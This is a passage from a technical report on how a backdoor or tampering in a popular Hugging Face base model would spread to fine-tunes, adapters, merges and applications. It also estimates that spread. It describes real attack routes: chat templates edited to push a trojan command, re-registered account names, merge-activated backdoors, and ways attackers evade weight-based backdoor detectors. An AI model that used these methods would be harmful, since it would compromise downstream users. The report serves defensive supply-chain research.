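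Applications can also use a model through a hosted service, which runs the model on its own computers and returns results for the text or images customers send. The customers' code contains the provider's name for the model, which may differ from the name on the Hub. Clarifai, for instance, offers what appears to be a sentiment classifier from the Hub under the shortened name *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments* and gives the original name only in the notes. If that model had a backdoor, every customer's product that used it could be affected, and a search for the original name would miss any product whose developers hadn't mentioned it.

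The number of private applications is best listed as unknown, next to the number of public ones found. No one has measured the ratio of private to public use, so multiplying the public count by a guess would only make the result look more complete than it is.

### Where the flagged models turned up

Nguyen and colleagues carried out the broadest of these searches. They took their list of 16,977 models from Insights DB, a database by the security company Protect AI, as of January 2026. Protect AI scans models on the Hub, and Hugging Face displays its warnings. The database's three main kinds of flag are for files that could run code when loaded, files that could run code while the model is running, and backdoors in the model's architecture.

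| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found | Share of all flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 22.1% | 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that publish packages | 68 | 0.4% | 185 packages |
| Spaces | 657 | 3.9% | 1,239 Spaces |
| Parents of other models | 136 | 0.8% | 419 children |

More than a fifth of the flagged models appear in public code, but hardly any have child models. Four parents account for almost half of the 419 children. Ultralytics/YOLO11, which detects objects in images, has 100, and the other three have 50, 32 and 24. All the children together had 22,963 downloads.

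For a more detailed analysis, the researchers kept only Python files that weren't tests, which left 1,156 files in 817 of the 5,040 repositories. They converted each file into a graph of how its parts depend on one another, then followed the model's name from where it appears to where the program uses it. Often the name goes straight into a loading function. In other programs it passes through variables or helper functions first, or the program loads the model only under certain conditions. The researchers found no code that checked a model's hash or origin before loading it, so these programs would load a compromised version as readily as a clean one.

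They then checked whether each program loaded the flagged file in a way that exposed the program to the particular flaw. By reading code without running it, they found 554 places in five software frameworks where a program loads a flagged model, and 553 of them lacked the relevant protection or had switched it off. The reviewers' summary, printed with the paper, notes that the paper provides no evidence that anyone could exploit these uses. The reviewers also point out that the rules for spotting unsafe use resemble those for flagging the models, which could make the high match rate less surprising.

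### The case of distilbert-student

The most widely referenced flagged model, apart from test models, is lxyuan/distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student, which the paper shortens to distilbert-student. It classifies text in 12 languages as positive, neutral or negative. Nguyen and colleagues found it in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. It also has 24 fine-tunes.

lxyuan, in *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student*, explains that the model started from distilbert-base-multilingual-cased and learned to imitate a larger model. A backdoor in the first of these would have been in the starting weights. But at least one version of the card names the parent only in its text and has no base_model tag. As with gemma-2b-it, a search by tags from the parent would have missed the model, its 24 fine-tunes and all the applications that use them.

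The flag concerns the model's file, which is in the pickle format and could in principle run code when loaded. Nguyen and colleagues describe no attack code in it, and they treat such flags as signs of risk rather than proof of malice. Of the 24 fine-tunes, four had moved to the safer safetensors format and the other 20 still used pickle. The researchers suggest that the vulnerability may have spread to some of these, though the evidence shows only that they share the parent's file format, not that they inherited any hidden code.

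A backdoor in the weights would survive a change of format, so the four converted models would be as exposed as the other 20. The number of affected models among the 24 would depend on their training.

Two of the 449 repositories belong to well-known projects. One is Spark NLP. Its version of the classifier is credited to another uploader, Lyubka, but judging by the name, it appears to be a copy of the same model. The other is activepieces, a platform for automating office tasks, which uses the model in its Hugging Face plugin and publishes container images. The plugin is written in TypeScript, a language mainly used for web software, so it may send text to a hosted copy of the model instead of loading the weights. In that case, the container images would include the model's name but not its weights.

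The downloads are harder to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues report over 655,000 accumulated downloads of the model, but Hugging Face listed 2.51 million in November 2024 and 1.32 million in March 2025. An all-time total shouldn't fall by three quarters, so all three are probably 30-day figures. If so, 655,000 downloads would average more than 1,200 a month for each of the 449 repositories and 82 Spaces, or about 41 a day. Private users could account for much of this, but so could a few automated systems that request the same file thousands of times, and the count doesn't separate the two.

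### How closely the flagged models resemble a backdoored base

The study is direct evidence that models with public warnings remain in circulation. It is much weaker evidence of how far a backdoor in a popular base model would spread, partly because most of the flags are not for backdoors. The researchers checked the flags on 289 flagged models mentioned in the Python files. Of these, 237 were flagged for code that could run on loading, 59 for code that could run during use (some had both flags), and none for a backdoor.

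Even the database's backdoor flags refer to an extra path in the network, not to altered weights. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-ONNX-200*, a page from the database's current host, describes this path as inactive until a trigger appears in the input. A scanner can look for such a path in the model's structure, but altered weights leave the structure unchanged. Some of these flags are also tentative. Palo Alto Networks' *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids* marks what seems to be a small reinforcement-learning model as "Suspicious".

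The flags for unsafe files may include many false alarms. Protect AI's *abyesses / finetuning-sentiment-model-5000-amazon_cm* rates a repository as unsafe although its weights are in safetensors. The only file listed there with the older .bin ending is training_args.bin, which normally stores training settings and isn't needed to run the model. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* also notes that code inside model weights "is not always malicious". JFrog claims that its competing scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives from existing scanners on the Hub. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it suggests that the list could contain well under 16,977 dangerous models.

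The flagged models are also a poor guide to how large a derivative tree can be, because they have unusually few children. Only 0.8% of them have a child, compared with 2.7% of all models on the Hub in mid-2025. The 16,977 flagged models have 419 children in total, while FLUX.1-dev alone had 32,173 direct derivatives. The total is low because of which models the scanners flagged, and a backdoor in one of the Hub's most popular base models could spread to many more derivatives.

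The counts of applications are more useful, but the true numbers could be higher or lower. Nguyen and colleagues call their figures a probable lower bound because they leave out private and undocumented use. This is reasonable for exposure in a broad sense, but 5,040 could be too high as a count of programs that actually run a flagged model, since many repositories may hold abandoned projects, tests or exercises. One of the paper's examples comes from a repository called HNU-AI-Experiment, which sounds like coursework. The figures also don't show how much of the code developers wrote before the warnings appeared, so they can't establish that people saw a warning and ignored it.

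The relevant measure for a weight backdoor is the number of programs that load the model and use its output, whether or not they load it in a safe format. The closest figure in the study is the 554 loading points, but these are places in code rather than separate applications, cover only five frameworks and may include code that never runs.

The attacker also needs a way to get the trigger into the model's input. Suppose four projects mention the spam filter with the "cobalt heron" backdoor. The first only compares it with other filters in a document, and the second loads it in an automated test with fixed messages. The third once used it to sort an archive of old mail, and the fourth uses it to filter a company's incoming mail. A code search finds all four, but the fourth is the only one where an outsider can send a new message containing the phrase and benefit from the result.

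One of the Spaces that load distilbert-student is called youtube_comments_sentiment. If it classifies YouTube comments, as its name suggests, anyone who can comment on a video could send the model a trigger. The harm would probably be small, since the worst result would be a mislabeled comment. The same model could do more damage in a system that decides which customer complaints a person reads, and that system would most likely be private.

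## How fast a compromise spreads and how slowly it can be withdrawn

Whether a derivative or application is exposed depends on when the attacker changed the weights and when the derivative's maker or the application downloaded them. If the attacker tampers with a checkpoint before its release, everything people build on it is exposed. If the attacker alters a repository that has been online for a year or two, most of the derivatives already exist, and many have clean weights.

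### Compromise at release and later alteration

The table shows the outcome for each kind of derivative. Pinning means loading a fixed revision of the base model instead of whichever revision its name currently points to.

| What uses the base | Base compromised before release | Base altered later: existing users | Base altered later: new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune or quantization | Exposed | Keeps its clean copy | Exposed if made from the altered version |
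| Merge | Exposed | Keeps its clean copy | Exposed if any parent contains the altered weights |
| Adapter, not pinned | Exposed | Exposed at the next download of the base | Exposed |
| Adapter, pinned | Exposed | Stays clean | Depends on the revision |
| Application that loads the base by name | Exposed | Exposed at the next download of the base | Exposed |
| Application that pins a revision or keeps its own copy | Exposed | Stays clean | Depends on the revision |

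An investigator can't fill in the last column from upload dates alone. Suppose a developer downloads a base model on Monday, an attacker alters it on Tuesday, and the developer publishes a fine-tune on Friday. The fine-tune is clean, although it appeared after the attack. Another developer might download the altered weights on Wednesday and publish a fine-tune of them months after the base is repaired. The base_model tag gives only the parent's name, not which version of the weights the developer used. A new quantization of an old, clean fine-tune is also clean, even if the base has since been altered.

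Pinning a model revision gives no protection if the weights were backdoored from the start, and it can delay recovery. When the publisher uploads repaired weights, unpinned adapters and applications get them at the next download, while pinned ones stay on the compromised revision until somebody updates the pin.

Base models change often enough that a malicious change might not stand out. Chen and colleagues searched repositories for changes made after the first upload, ignoring documentation edits and keeping only changes whose titles contained words such as "update" or "fix". Over about four months they found such changes in 13,666 of the models that have derivatives, or 28%. Some of these changes must have left the weights unchanged. Any that replaced the weights would have reached unpinned adapters without their owners doing anything.

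### How quickly derivatives accumulate

Laufer and colleagues plotted the growth of the ten largest families on the Hub from the creation dates of their models. The curves are S-shaped, with a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling off. A common formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

*N*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *N*(*t*) is the number of derivatives at time *t*, *K* is the final number, *r* sets how steep the curve is, and *t*₀ is the time when the tree reaches half its final size. If a tree ends up with 10,000 derivatives, reaches half that number in week 20, and has an *r* of 0.2 per week, it has about 1,200 derivatives in week 10 and 8,800 in week 30.

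If the base was compromised at release, discovering it in week 10 leaves 1,200 exposed derivatives, and waiting another ten weeks adds 3,800. If the attacker instead alters the base in week 30, at most 1,200 derivatives have yet to be made, and the main concern is how many of the existing 8,800 are unpinned adapters. Nobody knows *K* while a tree is still growing, so the formula is more useful for thinking about timing than for prediction.

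The Hub began logging creation dates on March 2, 2022, and gave every older model that same date, so the curves don't show how older trees grew before then. They also omit models that were taken offline before the researchers collected the data.

Chen and colleagues' tree sizes for March 12 and July 2, 2025 give actual rates. Combined with the models' release dates, they show how far growth had slowed:

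| Tree | Released | Models on March 12, 2025 | Average growth per week up to then | Average growth per week, March 12 to July 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | August 2024 | 22,725 | 710 | 630 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 10,919 | 330 | 185 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | April 2024 | 8,710 | 185 | 37 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | September 2023 | 10,288 | 135 | 58 |

FLUX.1-dev was still gaining derivatives at nearly its earlier pace, while Meta-Llama-3-8B had slowed to a fifth of its own. Deletions lower all these figures slightly, and the averages hide any burst just after release.

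None of the studies described here counts derivatives in the first days or weeks after a major release of 2025 or 2026. Chen and colleagues' count for the Qwen2.5-7B tree covers about nine months. Alibaba released the model in September 2024, and the tree had 9,999 models by July 2, 2025, an average of about 240 a week. The paper gives the release date as March 27, 2025, which would wrongly imply an average of more than 700 a week.

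The 2026 figures give only an upper limit on how fast a single Qwen release gained derivatives. The whole Qwen family gained 180 to 210 a day over the first seven months of the year, so no one release can have gained more than that for long. An investigator could chart the growth in any one base model's derivatives by listing them with their creation dates, but would have to do so soon after the model's release, before people delete some of them.

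### Additions and deletions across the Hub

Chen and colleagues report that people added an average of 27,311 models a week and deleted 6,190. In their method, they describe the period as 13 weeks, from March 1 to June 1, 2025, but in their results they report 17 weekly snapshots, from March 12 to July 2. The longer period is almost certainly correct, because they number the snapshots by calendar week, from 11 to 27, and give tree sizes for the first and last. The 17 snapshots allow 16 week-to-week comparisons.

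Only 7,432 of the weekly additions, or about 1,060 a day, were declared derivatives: 5,413 fine-tunes and adapters, 1,797 quantizations and 222 merges. Most belonged to existing families, and only 191 new families appeared each week. An attacker who alters an established base model therefore gets new derivatives from the first day, because developers are already building on it, whereas a model compromised at release starts with none and accumulates them over time.

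Weekly snapshots also miss any repository that appears and disappears between two Wednesdays, which matters because some malicious uploads last only hours.

### Minutes for applications, weeks for derivatives

Attacks on ordinary software packages have done damage in under two hours. The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports that attackers controlled PyTorch Lightning, a package for training models, for 42 minutes, and a Bitwarden password-manager package for 90 minutes. The altered versions stole passwords and keys from people who installed them in that time.

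At the rate in the table above, the FLUX.1-dev tree gains about three models in 42 minutes. Applications load models far more often. The small text-comparison model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, an average of about 5,000 download requests a minute, or roughly 213,000 in 42 minutes. Many of these requests are repeats or only check for a newer version, but a program that finds a newer version will normally download it. Even a brief alteration of a popular base could therefore reach many applications while producing almost no new derivatives.

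If the alteration lasted eight months, however, growth at FLUX.1-dev's rate would add about 22,000 models to the tree, nearly as many as it had in March 2025.

### A model altered after publication

In November 2026 an attacker changed their own models on the Hub after people had started downloading them, but didn't alter the weights. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories by the security project Malspark, which found five malicious ones.

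An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of them, on November 22 and 24. Each file ended with a hidden Windows program that could steal passwords. It came after the weights, in a part of the file that software for running models never reads. On November 26 the account rewrote the models' chat templates, the short programs that format a conversation before the model processes it. From then on, each model began every reply with a command that would start the hidden program. The Russian report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) points out that chatting with the model did not infect anyone. The user had to copy the command and run it.

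These models were GGUF files, which are full copies, so the timing table applies. Anyone who downloaded a model before November 26 and never updated it kept the old template. 黃 suggests in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that the attacker deliberately let a harmless version attract users before changing it.

The five repositories had a total of 2,428 downloads on November 27 and 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed them. These totals don't separate downloads made before the change from those made after it, or show how many people ran the command. Faisal treats 2,428 as an upper limit on the number of people affected at that point. That limit covers only copies from the Hub, and a copy of one of the other three models was still available from Ollama, a separate service for running models locally.

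The definition of blast radius used here excludes chat templates, but they can spread in a similar way because someone who converts or fine-tunes a model may copy its template along with the weights. A malicious template is much easier to find and remove than a backdoor in the weights. Malspark's free scanner can rebuild a clean file without changing the weights.

### Re-registered names

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker can sometimes replace a base model by taking over its name, without breaking into anyone's account.

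A model's full name on the Hub includes the account name, which becomes available again when an organisation deletes its account. Anyone can then register the account name, upload a different model under the old full name, and wait for programs that still load the model by that name.

Users get a warning in only one version of this attack. If the organisation deleted the model along with its account, programs that load the model fail until the attacker registers the old name and uploads a replacement, so their owners may notice and switch to another model. If the organisation transferred the model to another account before deleting its own, the Hub redirects requests for the old name to the new one, and the programs keep working. Once the attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the programs load the attacker's model without interruption.

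Unit 42 tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services that let customers run models from the Hub. On each, the researchers found a model that the service still offered although its original account no longer existed. They registered the account name, uploaded a test model, and gained access to the machine that ran it. They also found thousands of projects on GitHub that load models under names an attacker could claim. Unit 42 told Google in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for models whose accounts have disappeared.

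The test models contained code rather than altered weights, but the same route would work equally well for a weight backdoor. The backdoor would reach applications and unpinned adapters that refer to the old name. Pinning a revision would help, because the new repository wouldn't contain that revision and the download would fail.

This is good evidence that a replaced model can reach users who have done nothing wrong. It does not establish a rate of uptake, because the researchers took their test models down and published no download counts. The earlier atlas study found 1,612 parent models that no longer existed, but an attacker can take over only those whose account name is also available.

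### The 244,000 downloads of a fake OpenAI repository

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository with a far larger download count. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found it on May 7, 2026. The repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its model card almost word for word, but told users to run a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows. It reached first place on the Hub's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

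HiddenLayer considers both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its evidence is strongest for the likes. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits. The other 10 had different kinds of names.

HiddenLayer gives no such breakdown for the downloads, so the number of genuine ones is unknown. A single automated program could have produced all 244,000 in 18 hours, since that is fewer than four requests a second. Even a genuine download did no harm until the user ran the script. The figure is therefore useless for estimating how many people a compromised checkpoint would reach in a day, though the false popularity may have helped the repository attract real victims.

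The attack had probably started earlier. HiddenLayer found a nearly identical script in six repositories under another account, all dating from April 24. Most were named as GGUF versions of well-known models such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An investigator searching for derivatives by name could mistake such a repository for part of the tree.

### Whether a popular base has ever carried a planted backdoor

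None of the incident reports and studies described here, which run to late November 2026, documents a backdoor planted in the weights of a widely used base checkpoint. The incidents above involved scripts, hidden programs, chat templates or code in model files, as did the malicious models in The Next Web's account. That account also cites a much larger total from Protect AI of about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models.

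This silence is only weak evidence that no such backdoor exists. Even malicious code, which an analyst can read, sometimes goes unnoticed for a long time. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports that two models containing code that gave an outsider control of the user's machine seem to have stayed on the Hub for more than eight months. Hugging Face's scanner did not flag them. Both looked like tests of a new technique, and neither imitated a popular model, so few people would have had reason to examine them. A popular base model gets more attention, but a backdoor in its weights contains no code to read.

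Any estimate of the blast radius of a popular base is therefore hypothetical. There is no past case against which to check it.

### What deleting the base does

Hugging Face can take down a repository within days of a report, as it did in November 2026. This stops new downloads from that page but doesn't remove existing fine-tunes, merges and quantizations, or copies that people have uploaded elsewhere.

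Adapters are the exception, because they stop working when users can no longer load the base. This ends the exposure but also breaks the applications that use them. A user who has the base stored locally may notice nothing and keep running the compromised version. Others may restore service by finding a copy of the same base under another name, which could contain the same backdoor.

Replacing the files with clean weights is less disruptive, because unpinned adapters then load the clean weights at the next download, but the publisher must have a clean version. If an attacker altered an established repository, the previous revision should still be in its history. If the backdoor was present at release, the publisher may have to repeat part of the training. The publisher should keep the account, because deleting it could free the name for someone else to register.

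Deletions of parent models are already common. Chen and colleagues counted an average of 127 a week, which directly affected 299 derivatives and left 528 downstream models without a traceable lineage. The deleted models were mostly small, with two or three direct derivatives on average. Removing a base such as Llama-3.1-8B would affect thousands of derivatives at once and make the family tree harder to reconstruct just when investigators need it. Investigators should therefore save a snapshot of the links before the model's page is taken down.

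If nobody acted on a warning, exposed derivatives would disappear slowly. People deleted an average of 1,771 derived models a week, about 0.33% of those on the Hub. At that rate, half of them would be gone in roughly four years. The ten largest trees together lost only 238 models a week, so half of their models would take about ten years to disappear. These are rough projections, since people probably delete new uploads more readily than old ones.

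### Reaching the owners of derivatives

None of the sources described here reports a recall system on the Hub that would warn the owners of all derivatives when a parent model is found to be compromised. The closest thing is a model card field where an uploader can point to a newer version of the model. Chen and colleagues found that only 1,899 repositories (0.1%) used it. Even when the field is filled in, people see it only if they visit the old model's page.

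An investigator could instead post a warning on each derivative's page. Llama-3.1-8B's tree had 13,875 models in July 2025, so warning a tree of that size would require automation, and it would miss derivatives whose cards don't name a parent. The people who run applications are even harder to reach, because the Hub's public pages don't show who has downloaded a model.

Many owners would probably not respond. Only 37,685 derived models, 7% of the total, had a substantive change during the four months that Chen and colleagues studied. The other owners may have seen no need for one, but some must have finished with their projects long ago. Repairing a quantization takes little more than rerunning the conversion on a clean base, but a fine-tune has to be trained again, which requires the original data and enough computing power.

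### What pinning, signing and bills of materials would change

Unit 42 recommends pinning and suggests that organisations keep a checked copy of important models on their own storage. Both measures protect existing users against an altered repository or a re-registered name. They also delay repairs from reaching those users, so an organisation that pins its models needs some other way to learn about problems. Chen and colleagues also advise developers to keep local copies of important base models, in their case to protect against sudden deletions.

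A digital signature lets a user check that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. It would expose an alteration by someone who had broken into the account but didn't have the key. It would also expose a file uploaded under a re-registered name, or a fake such as Open-OSS/privacy-filter, if the user's software accepted only the key it expected. A signature gives no protection if the backdoor entered during training, before the publisher signed the file, or if the attacker has stolen the key.

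A publisher's signature on a base model also doesn't cover its derivatives, because fine-tuning produces a new file that the publisher never approved. Whoever fine-tuned the model can sign the new file, but that signature only identifies who made it and doesn't show that the base was clean.

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of everything that went into a product. Chen and colleagues want Hugging Face to provide one for every model, with its history and dependencies. To help trace a compromise, the list would have to record the base model's name and either its exact revision or a hash of its weights. After an alteration, an investigator could then search for every derivative that lists the compromised revision and ignore the ones made from earlier versions. The investigator would no longer have to guess from upload dates, and notification would be much faster.

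It would work only for models whose makers supply the information. Uploaders already omit the parent's name from about 31% of popular derivatives, so the Hub's upload tools would probably have to record the revision automatically. An attacker could also enter false information, but that matters less here because most makers of derivatives are unsuspecting users with no reason to lie.

### What backdoor detectors can find

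If a detector could reliably find a backdoor in a model's weights, publishers could check a base model before release, and owners could check their derivatives without knowing the trigger. Current detection methods do well in some experiments and badly in others.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, presents a method that doesn't run the suspect model at all. It subtracts the weights of a trusted base from those of a suspected fine-tune, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning also affects some fragments more than others, so the method compares the result with several clean fine-tunes of the same base:

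*z* = (*s* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *s* is the fragment's score in the suspect, *μ* is its average score in the clean fine-tunes, and *σ* is how much the score varies among them. The fragment with the highest *z* is the best guess at part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 fragments.

It found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two language models with fewer than half a billion weights. A version that corrects for the overall size of the changes flagged none of six clean models. Because these samples are small, the true detection rate could be as low as 81% and the false-alarm rate as high as 39% (one-sided 95% confidence bounds).

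Khilar also tested attackers who know about the method. One kept the backdoor out of the layers the method reads and disguised those layers, and the method then found 0 of 16 triggers. Another trained the model to keep the score that reveals a backdoor low. The method then failed on both backdoors at every setting, while the trigger still worked every time.

Khilar summarizes results for several other approaches, each from different models and tests:

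| Approach | Result |
|---|---|
| Run the model under 510 settings and look for triggers that capture its attention | Detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, with no false positives |
| Search for trigger phrases mathematically, in a public competition | Recall of about 0.16, similar to guessing with random sentences |
| Train a second model to read the suspect's weights | Recovered 0 of 100 triggers |
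| Classify adapters as clean or poisoned from their weights | AUROC of 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights, 0.65 for models with 7 billion |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the adapter classifier lost most of its power on the larger models, which are the size of many popular base models. The approach that caught 36 of 41 is more promising, but it missed 12%, and running a model under hundreds of settings takes far more work than scanning a file.

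There may also be a theoretical limit on detection. Khilar cites mathematical work showing that, for some kinds of network, an attacker can construct backdoors that no efficient test of the weights would detect. Those proofs assume that the attacker builds the weights directly. Other theoretical work argues that a backdoor installed by training on poisoned examples should be easier to find.

Khilar's method needs a trusted base to subtract, so it is poorly suited to a compromise at release, when no clean version exists. It suits an altered repository better, because the previous revision can serve as the reference, although comparing file hashes would already show that something had changed. The method also doesn't repair the model. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

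Error rates also limit where a detector is useful. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, scanning all 3.27 million models on the Hub would produce about 33,000 false alarms. Checking only the roots of the 117 trees that had more than 1,000 models in mid-2025 would produce about one, which a team of experts could investigate by hand.

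## Working one estimate through

No past attack shows how many derivatives a backdoor in a popular base model would reach, so an investigator has to estimate the number. To do this, they multiply the number of derivatives by the share that took in the compromised weights, then by the share of those in which the backdoor still works. For a hypothetical base model with 1,000 declared direct derivatives, the result is between 179 and 850 affected models, depending on how well the backdoor survives.

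### The formula

For each descendant *i* of the compromised checkpoint, let *e*ᵢ be 1 if the descendant is exposed and 0 if it isn't. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the backdoor still works in it above the chosen attack success rate. Then:

expected affected derivatives = Σ *e*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ

The sum includes both direct and indirect descendants. For a model several steps from the base, *p*ᵢ has to cover the whole sequence of changes, because multiplying the rates for single steps doesn't reliably give the overall rate.

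A second version weights each model by its downloads, *d*ᵢ:

expected downloads of affected derivatives = Σ *d*ᵢ × *e*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ

The earlier example of base checkpoint B and its derivatives (fine-tune F, adapter A, quantization Q and merge M) shows the difference. In this example, nobody has tested the trigger yet, so the investigator has to guess the probabilities. The download figures are also invented.

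| Model | *e* | *p* | Expected affected | Downloads | Expected affected downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | any | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 500 | 475 |
| Q | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5,000 | 4,750 |
| M | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 100 | 30 |
| Total | | | 2.2 | 15,600 | 5,255 |

F has the most downloads but adds nothing to either total, because it isn't exposed. Q accounts for 43% of the first total and 90% of the second.

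The weighted total has all the problems of download counts, so it is better for ranking models than for estimating how many people are at risk. It also leaves out downloads of the base itself, which need to be reported separately. In Chen and colleagues' data, models with children average about 28,000 downloads each and derived models about 500. At 500 downloads each, 537 affected derivatives would total about 270,000, and a base popular enough to have 1,000 derivatives could easily have more than that.

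Weighting by downloads can also change which kinds of derivative matter. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* found that the descendants of merged language models averaged 30% more downloads than those of comparable unmerged models. So merges may deserve more attention than their 2% share of derivatives suggests.

### A merge with several affected parents

A merge can receive the backdoor from any of its parents. Let *q*ⱼ be the probability that parent *j* has a working backdoor, and *s*ⱼ the probability that the backdoor survives the merge if it does. A simple rule for a merge with *k* parents is:

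*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*₁*s*₁) × (1 − *q*₂*s*₂) × … × (1 − *q*ₖ*s*ₖ)

Each bracket is the probability that the backdoor does not arrive through a given parent, and their product is the probability that it arrives through none of them. With two parents, each with *q* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.8, the probability that it arrives through at least one is 1 − 0.52², or 73%.

Multiplying the brackets is correct only if the parents' outcomes are independent, and in real model families they often aren't. Two fine-tunes of the same compromised base start with the same backdoor, and similar training may erase it from both or neither. If the two outcomes always matched, the probability in this example would be 48% instead of 73%.

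The rule also doesn't account for dilution. A clean parent has *q* = 0, so its bracket equals 1 and adding it doesn't change the result. But in the SMOKE tests, averaging in more clean models eventually disabled the backdoor. So an investigator has to lower *s* as the number of clean parents rises.

The rule fails for dormant backdoors. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes TrojanMerge, an attack in which each parent is safe by itself but the merged model answers up to 85.4% of harmful requests. Each parent has *q* = 0, so the rule would give a probability of zero.

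These flaws matter little in a typical tree. If 2% of 1,790 derivatives are merges, the rule affects only 36 models. But in the Mistral-7B-v0.1 tree, where merges make up 18%, a bad rule could distort the whole estimate.

### A base with 1,000 declared derivatives

The main calculation uses one exposure share and one survival share for all types of derivative.

| Step | Input | Where the input comes from | Models left |
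|---|---|---|---|
| Declared direct derivatives | 1,000 | Invented | 1,000 |
| Correct for missing links | × 1.41 | Measured on popular text-generation models | 1,406 |
| Add two later generations | × 1.27 | Measured on fine-tunes | 1,790 |
| Keep those made after the compromise | × 0.5 | Assumed | 895 |
| Keep those with a working backdoor: low | × 0.20 | Assumed | 179 |
| Keep those with a working backdoor: middle | × 0.60 | Assumed | 537 |
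| Keep those with a working backdoor: high | × 0.95 | Assumed | 850 |

The 1,406 comes from 0.97/0.69 before rounding to 1.41, and the 1,790 is rounded to the nearest ten.

The low survival share is for a backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning usually erases, and the high share is for one designed to persist. Nobody has measured this share across a real tree of derivatives. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, which studies training split among several participants, reports that a backdoor still succeeded in 60% of cases after later safety training. That figure matches the middle share by coincidence, since it measures how often the attack worked on one model rather than how many derivatives kept the backdoor.

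The middle result of 537 is an average, and the true number could be far from it. If each of the 895 exposed models independently had a 60% chance of keeping the backdoor, the number affected would fall between about 510 and 565 in 95% of cases. If every maker used the same recipe, the backdoor would survive in all 895 models or in none. With a 60% chance of survival, the average would still be 537. Real derivatives start with the same backdoor but differ in their training, so the uncertainty should lie between these extremes.

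### Which way each input is likely to err

The correction for missing links is probably too low for obscure models, and the calculation applies it only to direct derivatives. Later generations have missing links too. A chain of two fine-tuning links appears in the records only if makers declared both, so the count of such chains needs the correction twice:

- Single links: 191,072 × 1.41 ≈ 269,000
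- Chains of two links: 40,922 × 1.41² ≈ 81,000
- Later fine-tunes per direct fine-tune: 81,000 / (269,000 − 81,000) ≈ 0.43

Using 0.43 instead of 0.27 raises the total from 1,790 to about 2,000. The higher total is likely too high, because some makers name an earlier ancestor instead of the direct parent, which keeps the model in the tree.

The generation factor of 1.27 could be too high or too low. It is based on fine-tunes, which have descendants far more often than quantizations or adapters do, so applying it to every direct derivative overcounts later generations. If 35% of the 1,406 direct derivatives are fine-tunes, as on the Hub as a whole, and only those have descendants, the later generations contain about 133 models instead of 380. But the factor also omits the quantizations, adapters and merges that people make from fine-tunes. Where these are common, as in the Llama-3.1-8B tree,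 1.27 is much too low.

The exposure share of one half is a guess about timing, and it's likely too low if the tree contains many unpinned adapters, which are exposed whatever their age. The next table divides the 1,790 derivatives by type, using the Hub's approximate mix, and treats every adapter as exposed. It keeps one half for the other types and assigns a survival share to every type.

| Type | Derivatives | Exposed | Assumed survival | Affected |
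|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes | 626 | 313 | 60% | 188 |
| Adapters | 788 | 788 | 95% | 748 |
| Quantizations | 340 | 170 | 95% | 162 |
| Merges | 36 | 18 | 60% | 11 |
| Total | 1,790 | 1,289 | | 1,109 |

The result is about twice the earlier 537, and adapters account for two thirds of it. Some of that increase is too high, because pinned adapters stay clean, as do adapters that load an old, clean fine-tune instead of the base. The 95% survival share for adapters is also unmeasured. But the table shows how much the estimate can depend on adapters, which the simpler calculation doesn't separate from other derivatives.

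Splitting by type is worth the effort mainly for large trees. Chen and colleagues, who count adapters as fine-tunes, found only one type of derivative in 82% of trees, and these trees average three models each. The 1,174 trees with all three of their types average 466 models. If a model's card doesn't give its type, the investigator can assign the most common type among the model's siblings. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* reports that this method was right 80% of the time, compared with 61% for choosing the most common type overall.

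The share of derivatives in which the backdoor survives depends on the attacker. Researchers tend to publish backdoors that work well. A careless attacker's backdoor might therefore survive less often than published results suggest, but a careful attacker could copy the most persistent design available.

Every total also leaves out private derivatives. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* argues that companies and research laboratories hold many more models than the public repositories do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that nobody can generally monitor open-weight models centrally. The omission makes the estimate too low as a count of all derivatives, but there is no measured factor for correcting it.

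### Changing one input at a time

The calculation multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The inputs with the widest plausible ranges therefore matter most. The table starts from the middle result of 537 and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low value | High value | Affected models | High result divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-link factor | 1.0 | 1.9 | 381 to 724 | 1.9 |
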